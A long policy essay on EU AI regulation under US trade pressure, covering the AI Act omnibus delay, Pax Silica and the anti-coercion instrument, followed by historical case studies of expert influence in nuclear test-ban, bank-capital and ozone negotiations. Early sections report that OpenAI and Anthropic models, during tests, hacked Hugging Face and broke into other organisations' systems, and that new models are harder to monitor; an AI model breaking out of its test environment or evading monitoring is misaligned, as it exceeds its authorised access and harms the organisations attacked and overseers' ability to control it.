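The complaint is weaker against the AI Act. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on how much computing power was used in training, so a French or Chinese developer above the threshold has the same duties as OpenAI. European manufacturers and banks also have to follow the rules on high-risk uses. Enforcement could still look one-sided. So far the AI Office has asked two companies, both American, detailed questions about safety incidents, although the responsible commissioner says that others have had incidents too.

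### What changed in the AI Act and what did not

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act as part of its digital omnibus package. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed on the changes in May 2026.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
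| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | August 2027 | Covered by machinery law instead |
| Enforcement against general-purpose models | August 2026 | No change |

Because of the delay, employers can use software to rank job applicants for another 16 months without the checks on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight that the Act will require. Some public bodies and companies will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. That duty now begins on 2 December 2027, and the AI Office is still testing the form for it, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

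The rules for the most capable models came into force on time, during a crisis. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during tests. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, also during tests. An official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission before they told the public.

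The AI Office followed up in October by consulting its panel of independent scientists and then asking the companies about security, outside testing and how they monitor models in use, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more pointed questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

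On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the replies. A finding against either company could cost it up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. These models were still being tested. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Act does not apply during testing but begins to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Under that reading, a regulator whose power comes from controlling sales would have some authority over models before they are sold.

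### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The order of events partly supports the view that American pressure caused the delay. In early July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in the AI Act. Trump made his threat in August, when officials in Brussels knew that a dispute over technology rules could reopen a trade deal that was only weeks old. In November the Commission proposed a delay.

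But Europeans had asked for a delay before Trump made his threat. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025. In July dozens of large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay, and the heads of Siemens and SAP wanted the law rewritten. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose competitiveness report had become a guide for the Commission, backed pausing the rules for high-risk systems.

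The technical standards were also late. The Commission had asked the European standards bodies to finish them by April 2025, and they were far from ready. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the Act. Without one, it has to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight means and hope that the authorities agree. Some governments had not even named the authorities that would enforce the rules.

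The best evidence of what caused the changes is which rules changed. The duties that changed were the ones that lacked standards and that European industry had campaigned against. The rules that trouble American companies most, which are the DMA, the DSA and the duties for general-purpose models, stayed largely the same. If Washington had been the main force, those rules should have softened first. For general-purpose models, the code of practice served the purpose of the missing standards, and the rules started on time. The omnibus even extended the AI Office's supervision to many products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

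The machinery exemption can also be explained without American pressure. Parliament and governments added it while negotiating over the Commission's November 2025 proposal, which had not included it, and its main beneficiaries include German engineering companies.

The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* presents the omnibus as part of a wider turn from regulation to growth, and mentions AI strategies in Canada and Singapore alongside it. That would suggest a common cause other than American threats against Brussels. But Canada and Singapore were also facing American tariffs, so the comparison doesn't rule out American pressure.

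The delay would probably have happened without any American threat, although perhaps later or for a shorter time. The threats may have helped commissioners who already wanted a delay to win an argument they had been losing in July, just as foreign pressure helped minorities within governments at the Bonn summit. Postponing rules that nobody could yet apply properly also let those commissioners look flexible while giving up little. The proposal did not satisfy Washington, though they may have hoped it would. Lutnick made his steel offer five days after the Commission published it.

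### Cutting off the models

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, but the Commerce Department can bring them back whenever it chooses, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan.

The order was denial rather than coercion, because it applied to every foreigner and came with no demand that anyone could meet. It still affects later bargaining, because European governments, which had known in theory that Washington could cut off American AI, have now seen it do so to allies without negotiation.

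A threat built on that precedent may be weaker than it looks, because a target gives in only if doing so makes it safer. Suppose that losing the models would cost Europe €10 billion, and that Europeans see a 20% chance of a cutoff if they enforce the AI Act and a 2% chance if they don't. Giving in would then reduce their expected loss by €1.8 billion. But the June order applied to the EU even though it was about to join an American technology alliance. If Europeans see a 15% chance of a cutoff even when they cooperate, giving in would save them only €500 million.

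The cutoff also gave other countries a reason to look for alternatives. Virkkunen called it "another wake-up call", Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. Some 46 countries are now putting public money into about 135 national AI projects. Cameron Kerry, who was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance in 2013, expects the cutoff to do similar damage. European distrust outlasted the reforms that followed the leaks, and the EU's top court twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States. But Kerry thinks no country, including the United States and China, can build AI entirely alone. For the next few years, Europe's alternatives will be worse models, so they only slightly improve the outcome it would face if negotiations failed.

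A long cutoff would remove much of the AI Office's power. A developer that does not offer a model in Europe has few duties under the AI Act, so the office can demand little from it. The model's risks can still reach Europe, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

The Commission also wanted access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting selected organisations use the model to find security flaws. It was therefore seeking help from a company it supervises, and Washington could have blocked that help. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in the same week that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". No public evidence shows that the Commission softened any question to Anthropic to get access, and the November questions suggest that it didn't.

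### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

In June the EU was joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, whose Commission department contains the AI Office, signed its founding declaration at the State Department on 23 June, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece signed the same day.

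The EU had its own reasons to join. Corriere Comunicazioni's *Pax Silica, la mossa Ue sui chip* explains that the EU had just published plans to expand its chip industry, and that European factories need secure supplies of materials and machinery. The declaration is not legally binding. France was still among the most vocal sceptics. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a report that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, gave sceptics some grounds for concern when he told the Financial Times that it would help to shape an alternative to UN efforts that stress "digital sovereignty", an idea he thinks leads countries into wasteful duplication.

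In November Washington asked the members for further commitments. The San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which Tulsa Today published in full, states that economic security is fundamental to national security. Its definitions of the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" that signatories should protect together are broad enough to include knowledge, ports and digital platforms. The State Department proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

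EU countries objected to the vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), published three days before the signing. The worry about autonomy is plausible. The text doesn't oblige signatories to change their safety laws, but a working group on "pro-innovation" policy would give American officials a regular occasion to argue that the AI Act holds back innovation, in a forum about chips and minerals that Europe needs. This would link the two issues without a threat, and European governments would find it much harder to refuse than a demand from the president.

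The published text appears to accommodate only one of the three objections, with a footnote stating that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to artificial intelligence.

Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were due to follow that week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Ten days later, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted only the United States and nine others. The Chinese state newspaper is hostile to the project and may have missed a later signature, so the EU's position in early December is uncertain. Signing would not bind the EU in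 any case. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* argues that the danger lies in the rules that come afterwards, if Europe coordinates its restrictions with Washington without getting guaranteed access to technology in return.

### The anti-coercion instrument

The EU's anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since December 2023, applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a decision. Trump's threat of August 2025 fits that description closely. If talks fail, the Commission can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts or the suspension of some intellectual property rights. Against the United States, the limits on services matter most because American technology companies earn a great deal in Europe.

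In Nash's model, the instrument protects a regulator by making American threats more expensive to carry out. Suppose a tariff would cost the EU 30 and the United States 10. The threat is then worth 10 to Washington, half the difference between the two costs. Retaliation that cost the United States another 12 and the EU another 4 would reduce the threat's value to 6. If Washington thinks there is only a 25% chance of retaliation, the threat is still worth 9.

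Washington has good reason to think EU retaliation is unlikely. A US president can announce a tariff in an afternoon, but the EU's process for responding to coercion can take months. The Commission can take about four months to examine a case, and the Council then has eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has occurred. That decision needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland could together block it. If the Council does find coercion, the EU then holds more talks with the foreign government.

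The EU did not use the instrument after the August threat, nor over steel or the visa bans. It came closest to doing so in January 2026, in a dispute unrelated to technology. Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs unless Denmark sold Greenland, and President Emmanuel Macron of France called for the EU to activate the instrument. Trump dropped the threat four days later, after American share prices fell and he held talks with NATO's secretary general. The prospect of EU retaliation may have contributed, but its effect can't be separated from that of the other events.

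European governments have several reasons to hold back from retaliating. Countries that export heavily to the United States would suffer first if Washington answered with more tariffs. Restricting American cloud and AI services would hurt the European companies that run on them. Most EU members also rely on the United States for defence, and they wanted its support for Ukraine. The Atlantic Council's study of transatlantic cooperation argues that without more unity, Europe's tools for economic security will stay hard to use. In 2026 the Commission mostly answered American demands by repeating that its laws were not negotiable. That is easy to say, and it has so far been true of the DMA and the DSA.

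A safety regulator can't activate the instrument and must rely on 15 governments to risk a trade war over a rule that most of their voters have never heard of. Those governments would more likely take that risk for a principle, such as the EU's right to make its own laws, than for the AI Act's reporting deadlines.

### How much influence the AI Office has had

The AI Office is strongest at implementing existing rules. Two of the world's leading AI companies have reported incidents to it and answered its questions after a year of American threats against related laws, though no treaty required them to. But it still depends on companies for its information. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil-society groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity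 to check those declarations.

The office has also put its concerns on the international agenda, at least on the European side. Virkkunen has cited the Hugging Face attack in arguing for global AI rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Washington had not been persuaded before the November elections, and the EU renewed its effort after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. There is no sign yet that a Congress friendlier to regulation will change the administration's position.

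The AI Office takes part indirectly in talks with the United States. Viola signed for the EU in June, and a European delegation was in Washington the following week to plan a dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. The trade commissioner handles tariffs, and the office has no formal role in deciding what the EU will concede to avoid them.

The AI Office's effect on texts is hard to separate from that of the European Commission, which it is part of. The office organised the drafting of the code of practice, which survived an American objection. But the Commission also proposed delaying the high-risk duties, and the office can't publicly oppose the Commission. If its staff argued against the delay, they left no record of it.

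A trade threat could hurt the AI Office most when the commissioners decide whether to impose a penalty. In September 2025 the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, reportedly held up a competition fine against Google because of the tariff talks. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. Later fines against X and Google also suggest that threats have not stopped enforcement, although nobody outside the Commission can tell whether they made the penalties smaller. All of those cases were under older laws. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. If the AI Office recommends a penalty for OpenAI or Anthropic, the commissioners will decide on it while Washington is still considering its Section 301 investigation.

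## Whether technical expertise is a source of power

Most bodies that test AI can't close a market or impose a fine, but they can offer a government knowledge of what the models do. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether such knowledge gives experts influence of their own or only helps governments get what they already wanted. Three negotiations often cited in that dispute, on nuclear tests, bank capital and the ozone layer, support different conclusions.

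### Haas's argument and the objections to it

Peter Haas made the best-known case for expert influence in a special issue of the journal International Organization (1992). Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the article that opens the issue, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

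- principled beliefs, such as that governments should protect people from avoidable cancers;
- causal beliefs, such as that a certain chemical destroys ozone;
- tests of validity, meaning standards for what counts as good evidence;
- a common policy enterprise, a set of problems that they work on for the public good.

Members of an epistemic community, as Haas used the term, share both aims and causal beliefs. Economists as a profession don't qualify because their aims differ, but Keynesian economists might. Members of a lobby share aims but not causal beliefs. Haas also expected experts in an epistemic community to withdraw from a debate if new evidence undermined their theory, which lobbyists would not do. A safety regulator isn't an epistemic community either, since agencies also protect their budgets and missions, but its staff may belong to one.

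Haas's argument begins with uncertainty. A minister who knows exactly what other governments want may still not know whether a chemical is harming the atmosphere, and so can't tell what is in the country's interest. But uncertainty can suit the powerful. A government that prefers the status quo can call for more research and lose nothing while it waits, and Haas conceded that leaders use data to justify a "wait and watch" policy. At the International Maritime Organization in October 2025, unfinished guidelines gave hesitant governments a respectable reason to postpone the carbon price.

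Uncertain leaders turn to experts, often after a crisis has shown that the usual routines don't work. But leaders choose which experts to ask, and they may want support for a decision they have already made, or someone to blame if it goes wrong. Haas accepted this, but replied that experts consulted for political reasons sometimes push policy towards goals the leader never had in mind.

The argument also holds only if experts agree, since a minister who hears two opposite answers is no better informed than before. Haas admitted that when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. International talks make this worse because the factions may form along national lines.

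Finally, the advice has to change what governments want. Experts can do this by showing a government who would gain and lose from a policy, or by ruling out options that wouldn't work. If they also get posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the crisis. It is hard to show that the government would have wanted something else without the advice. Haas and his contributors tried to do so by comparing the same country at different times, and by comparing countries where experts were active with countries where they were not.

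Research on epistemic communities risks being circular, because if a group counts as one only when its members agree and pursue a policy together, researchers will tend to find such groups where experts did well. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the idea had not developed much and that most research still looked narrowly at groups of scientists. A fair test has to include a negotiation in which governments gave experts a large role and the experts disagreed.

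### Krasner's reply: experts find the deals and power picks one

Stephen Krasner studied negotiations over radio frequencies, satellites and telephone networks, and concluded that governments mostly argued about which agreement on the Pareto frontier to choose. The Pareto frontier is the set of agreements that can't be changed to make one side better off without making the other worse off. Engineers can show that two countries broadcasting on the same frequency will interfere with each other, but not which country should switch.

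Suppose that two governments would each gain nothing if talks failed, and that three deals are possible.

| Deal | Gain to side 1 | Gain to side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 60 |
| C | 25 | 25 |

Without expert advice the governments might settle on C, perhaps because it is the only deal they have thought of. Experts can help both sides by discovering A and B, either of which is better for everyone than C. But their analysis gives no reason to choose A over B. Under Nash's rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, A and B tie at 1,800.

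Now side 1 threatens a tariff that would take 20 points from side 2 and 5 from side 1 if the talks failed. Relative to that outcome, A gives side 1 a gain of 65 and side 2 a gain of 50, with a product of 3,250. B gives gains of 35 and 80, with a product of 2,800. A now has the higher product, so the threat leads to A. Side 2 gets the less favorable split, but its 30 points are still 5 more than it would have had under C.

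Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, describe three ways Krasner thought states use power in such situations. A powerful state can decide who takes part, move first and leave the others to adapt, or change the payoffs with threats and promises. Weak states have some defences. In the International Telecommunication Union, each state has one vote, so other members could not ignore poor countries when allocating frequencies and satellite positions.

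James Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, thought that Haas and Krasner had both separated things that belong together. Haas had almost no theory of bargaining. Krasner assumed that governments reach the Pareto frontier, but showing this would have required proof that no better agreement existed. Sebenius sees experts as a coalition of people with shared beliefs who change which agreements the parties think are possible.

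His point applies to the example once the payoffs are uncertain. If side 2 sees a 50% chance that A is worth only 10 to it, A has an expected value of 20 and C looks better again. Whoever can settle that doubt helps determine whether A is available. So the side that would gain from A wants trusted experts, while the side that prefers C, or no deal, has a reason to prolong the doubt.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

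The nuclear test ban is a good case for checking these ideas because the governments consulted experts first. By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing an end to nuclear tests. The United States wanted a working system for detecting violations before it signed anything, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to monitor a ban. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political question, but agreed a month later.

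Eisenhower's choice of delegates reflected the split in his government. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the three Americans were Ernest Lawrence, who opposed a test ban; Robert Bacher, a moderate supporter; and James Fisk, the chairman, whom officials considered neutral. The secretary of state said they would need no political guidance. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, while the State Department sent three fairly junior observers.

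Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. They agreed quite easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. The CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* records their agreement that radioactive debris was an effective way to identify a nuclear explosion. But a deep underground test releases no debris and leaves only seismic waves, which look much like those of an earthquake. The experts had data from just one such test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier.

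Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe how negotiators settled on the number of monitoring posts. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, then suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted a system based on his plan. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining 20 to 100 suspicious events a year.

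The five-kiloton threshold was partly a compromise, because the experts could use seismology to estimate the smallest explosion a given number of posts would detect, but not to decide how small an explosion mattered. They also left open who would order an inspection. The Western side wanted every unidentified event inspected, and the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with each member holding a veto.

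Still, the conference had an effect for about four months. Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations the day after the conference ended, and offered to stop testing for a year once they began. This is how expert influence should work, according to Haas.

### How the consensus broke down

In October 1958 the United States carried out another series of underground tests, Hardtack II. When the talks resumed in January, the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva system would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, four times the agreed threshold. The number of earthquakes that resembled a given explosion might be ten to fifteen times higher than the experts had thought. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk had warned American officials that the figures could still change, although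 he considered them much more reliable than the Rainier data.

A theory from Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, did further damage. He calculated that setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, because the cavity keeps the blast from crushing the surrounding rock and much less of the energy turns into seismic waves. At that factor, a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would produce the seismic signal of a one-kiloton explosion. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it.

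The two sides sent their scientists back to Geneva in November 1959, and this time the scientists disagreed about almost everything. Barth found from the verbatim records that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans differed widely on whether a ban was desirable. No scientist took the other side's position on the American seismograph. The Soviet side wanted to leave out readings from stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where seismic waves arrive weakly, while the Americans insisted on using all the data.

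These choices led to two formulas for the seismic magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The two lines cross at about 45 kilotons, so the experts roughly agreed on large explosions. For a one-kiloton explosion, the Americans predicted a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet scientists predicted 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so monitors would have to distinguish a one-kiloton test from about 25,000 earthquakes a year by the American estimate, but from 3,000 by the Soviet estimate.

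Barth found no sign that either government had told its scientists to distort the results. The governments influenced the outcome by choosing the questions. The American instructions, which the secretary of state and Fisk had helped write days earlier, called for a new estimate of what the system could detect, while the Soviet agenda excluded one. With so little data, honest scientists could defend either position, and each group had reason to examine the other's assumptions more closely than its own.

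Later evidence partly supported each side. Tests with chemical explosives supported Latter's theory, though the reduction was smaller than a factor of 300. The American estimate for earthquakes was far too high. In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero.

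The American error may also have hidden a favorable agreement. In 1960 Washington proposed to ban all underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. Moscow accepted the threshold but also wanted a halt to smaller tests and would not agree to an inspection quota. A magnitude of 4.75 actually corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at what became the main Soviet site, so the limit would have constrained the Soviet Union far more than either government knew. Sebenius's criticism of Krasner applies here, because neither side could bargain over its place on the frontier without knowing where the frontier was.

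### The number of inspections and the treaty of 1963

From 1960 the dispute narrowed to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the Soviet Union. The United States asked for 20 and the Soviet Union offered three. Khrushchev later refused all inspections, but on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, he said he would accept two or three, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. President Kennedy wanted eight to ten.

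Experts could say something useful about the difference between three inspections a year and nine. By 1962, American research suggested that 10 to 15 events above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there are 12 such events, one of them is a secret test, and inspecting the site of a test always reveals it. Inspectors who choose sites at random will find the test 25% of the time with three visits and 75% of the time with nine. If three of the 12 events are tests, three visits have a 62% chance of catching at least one. Seismologists could not say whether 62% was enough to deter cheating, or how much spying the Soviet Union should put up with to allow the inspections. Even Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

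In July 1963 Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow. The American team included a seismologist, Frank Press, but the Soviets said their own seismologists were away or unavailable. On the first day of talks, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections, according to a Harriman cable quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Ten days later the negotiators had a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, so it no longer needed inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

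The governments that negotiated the 1963 test ban treaty seem to have demanded certainty about detection mainly where they wanted to go on testing. The treaty exempted underground tests, on which the experts had not agreed. But it banned tests in outer space without any system of verification, even though an American panel had concluded in 1962 that they would be hard to detect. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive programme of underground tests a condition of their support for the treaty.

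Later events are stronger evidence against the view that missing knowledge was the main obstacle. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. The governments did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, and nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in those three decades. Scientific uncertainty had given opponents of a ban a strong argument, but they kept preventing one for years after that uncertainty was gone.

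The experts had more success with ideas than with thresholds. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) argued that American specialists played a key part in spreading the idea of arms control, even though they were several factions with some common ground. The shared fear of fallout also helped. After heavy testing in 1961 and 1962, scientists measured more radioactivity worldwide, and some warned about radioactive iodine in milk. A ban on tests in the air reduced that danger for everyone without requiring either side to admit inspectors.

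### The Basel accord: regulators who could make threats

Bank supervisors are safety regulators with an advantage over seismologists, because they can decide who does business in their country. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, made up of central banks and supervisors from twelve rich countries, agreed on how much capital an international bank must have. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. From the end of 1992, the minimum was 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary company loans, $4 million for the same amount of home mortgages, and none for rich countries' government bonds.

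The accord grew out of the debt crisis of 1982, when Mexico and other countries could not repay American banks. Congress wanted the banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they would lose business to foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks, which held less capital. Holding more capital does make lending more expensive. If shareholders expect 15% a year and depositors 5%, raising capital from $4 to $8 for every $100 of loans adds 40 cents a year to a bank's costs, so a rival without the rule can lend at a rate 0.4 percentage points lower. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein called this the regulator's dilemma, because a supervisor who makes banks safer also makes them less competitive unless other countries do the same.

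The committee had discussed common standards for years without agreeing on any. In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a standard of their own and suggested that they might apply it to foreign banks that wanted to operate in New York and London. No large international bank could give up both markets. Japan reached an agreement with them within the year, and the full committee published its proposal in December.

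All three of Krasner's uses of power appear here. Twelve countries wrote rules that more than a hundred later adopted. Washington and London moved first, and the threat of exclusion changed the consequences of refusing. The committee didn't derive the 8% from a model of how banks fail. Japan won its banks the right to count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital, which suited banks with large portfolios in a rising market.

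Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors took the argument furthest in "Redistributive Cooperation" (1998). In their account, American politicians had to satisfy voters angry about bank rescues without hurting the banks, so they shifted the cost to foreign competitors. On this view, the accord was more a transfer from Japanese banks to American ones than a solution to a shared problem.

Kapstein gave shared knowledge a larger role. In his account, the debt crisis had shown supervisors in several countries that it was dangerous for banks to hold too little capital, and without that common view the British would have had little reason to join the Americans. But his article in the 1992 special issue also stressed that these regulators differed from a true epistemic community because they answered to legislatures and looked after their own countries' banks. Haas's introduction treats them as a separate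 kind of expert group for that reason.

The two accounts differ mostly over motive, and the record fits a mixture of both. Bank failures can spread across borders, so Japan had something to gain from safer foreign banks, though probably not enough to accept the American definition of capital unprompted. The threat to close two markets got the agreement signed. The supervisors' expertise mattered most in the design. Legislators had neither the time nor the knowledge to decide how to compare a mortgage in Osaka with a company loan in Ohio, so the regulators had wide influence over the text.

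### The Montreal Protocol: science, trade and industry

The ozone agreement is usually the best case for the view that technical expertise is a source of power. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Community signed a protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

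In his own study of this case for the special issue, Haas argued that atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials had framed the problem, identified specific policies, and helped bring about the result they wanted. Nobody could have noticed the danger without them, since the ozone layer is invisible and the cancers would appear decades later. They also changed what governments thought the stakes were. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion, and that they would gain more than $1.3 trillion from the same cuts even if no other country made any. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used these figures in "Of Montreal and Kyoto" (2007) to explain why the United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol but rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

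Industry's interests explain part of the timing. DuPont, the largest producer, and other American companies began to support international limits in 1986. They expected the United States to restrict CFCs again, and preferred rules that also bound their European competitors. Large chemical companies were also well placed to sell the substitutes. European producers, which still supplied the spray-can market that American producers had lost, wanted no more than a cap on production.

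Trade measures also contributed to the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 US senators introduced bills to restrict imports from countries that did not control CFCs, and the protocol required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members. This was coercion by the usual test, because it threatened existing trade. The threat grew as more countries joined. Suppose a country would save 10 by staying out. If members account for a third of its export market, it might lose 4 in trade, so it stays out. If they account for nearly all of it, it loses 12 and joins.

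The 50% cut was a negotiated compromise, not the result of any atmospheric model. American negotiators first asked for a cut of about 95% over time, while the Europeans wanted something close to a freeze.

The industry and trade explanations don't entirely compete with the scientific one, though, because the research helped create the interests that produced the treaty. Until scientists found a problem with a cheap and useful gas, companies had no reason to develop substitutes for it, and nobody would have threatened to restrict imports over it.

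The clearest sign that evidence changed minds came after the Montreal Protocol was signed. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March a panel of more than a hundred scientists, organised by the US space agency, reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere too, and linked the Antarctic loss to CFCs. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. It may also have had commercial reasons, but those had not changed since 4 March.

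The Montreal Protocol then gave experts a permanent role by requiring regular scientific and technical assessments. It also lets its members tighten the timetable without negotiating a new treaty, and in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000. But the question of who should pay could not be settled by technical assessment. China and India stayed out until the rich countries set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. The fund was initially $160 million and would rise to $240 million if both joined.

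### When expertise changed the outcome

The cases differ on four conditions that seem to matter: whether the experts agreed, whether all sides feared the same harm, how much was at stake in dividing the gains, and whether there was work that only experts could do.

| | Tests in the air | Underground tests | Bank capital | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | Broad from 1958 | Four months, then a split by nationality | On the need for capital, less on how to count it | Broad by 1987, strong from 1988 |
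| Shared fear of the harm | Yes: fallout | Weak | Partial | Yes: skin cancer |
| Stakes in dividing the gains | Low | High: spying and new weapons | High: Japanese and American market shares | High for poor countries until the fund |
| Work only experts could do | Sampling debris | Telling tests from earthquakes | Setting risk weights | Measuring ozone, assessing substitutes |
| What expertise changed | Made a ban easier to accept | Started the talks, then gave opponents arguments | The text | The agenda, the text and later decisions |

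Four cases can't show how much each condition contributes, and the conditions overlap. Experts agree more easily when their countries have little at stake in the answer. In the dispute over underground tests, the same seismologists might have settled their formulas within a year or two if they had met only at ordinary scientific conferences. A split among experts can therefore result from a conflict over gains, as well as cause negotiations to fail.

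Agreement among experts is clearly not enough on its own. Seismologists could meet the 1963 standard by the late 1960s but got no comprehensive ban, and nuclear inspectors were right about Iraq in 2003 without stopping the invasion. Haas similarly concluded from John Ikenberry's study of economic planning after the Second World War, in the same special issue, that experts could bring governments together only in areas away from the main political fights.

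A tariff threat can draw a technical clause into political disputes by giving exporters a stake in it. The threatened government then has a reason to look for experts who consider the clause unnecessary. This can weaken a regulator's influence even if no one disputes its competence.

*Integrating theories of international regimes* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 2000) suggests that theories based on power and interests are incomplete without an account of causal beliefs, because governments act on what they believe their options to be. The cases support this modest version of Haas's claim. Knowledge mattered most in establishing that a problem existed and what an agreement could look like. Krasner's account better explains the numbers that governments settled on, such as 8% of assets or 50% of CFCs.

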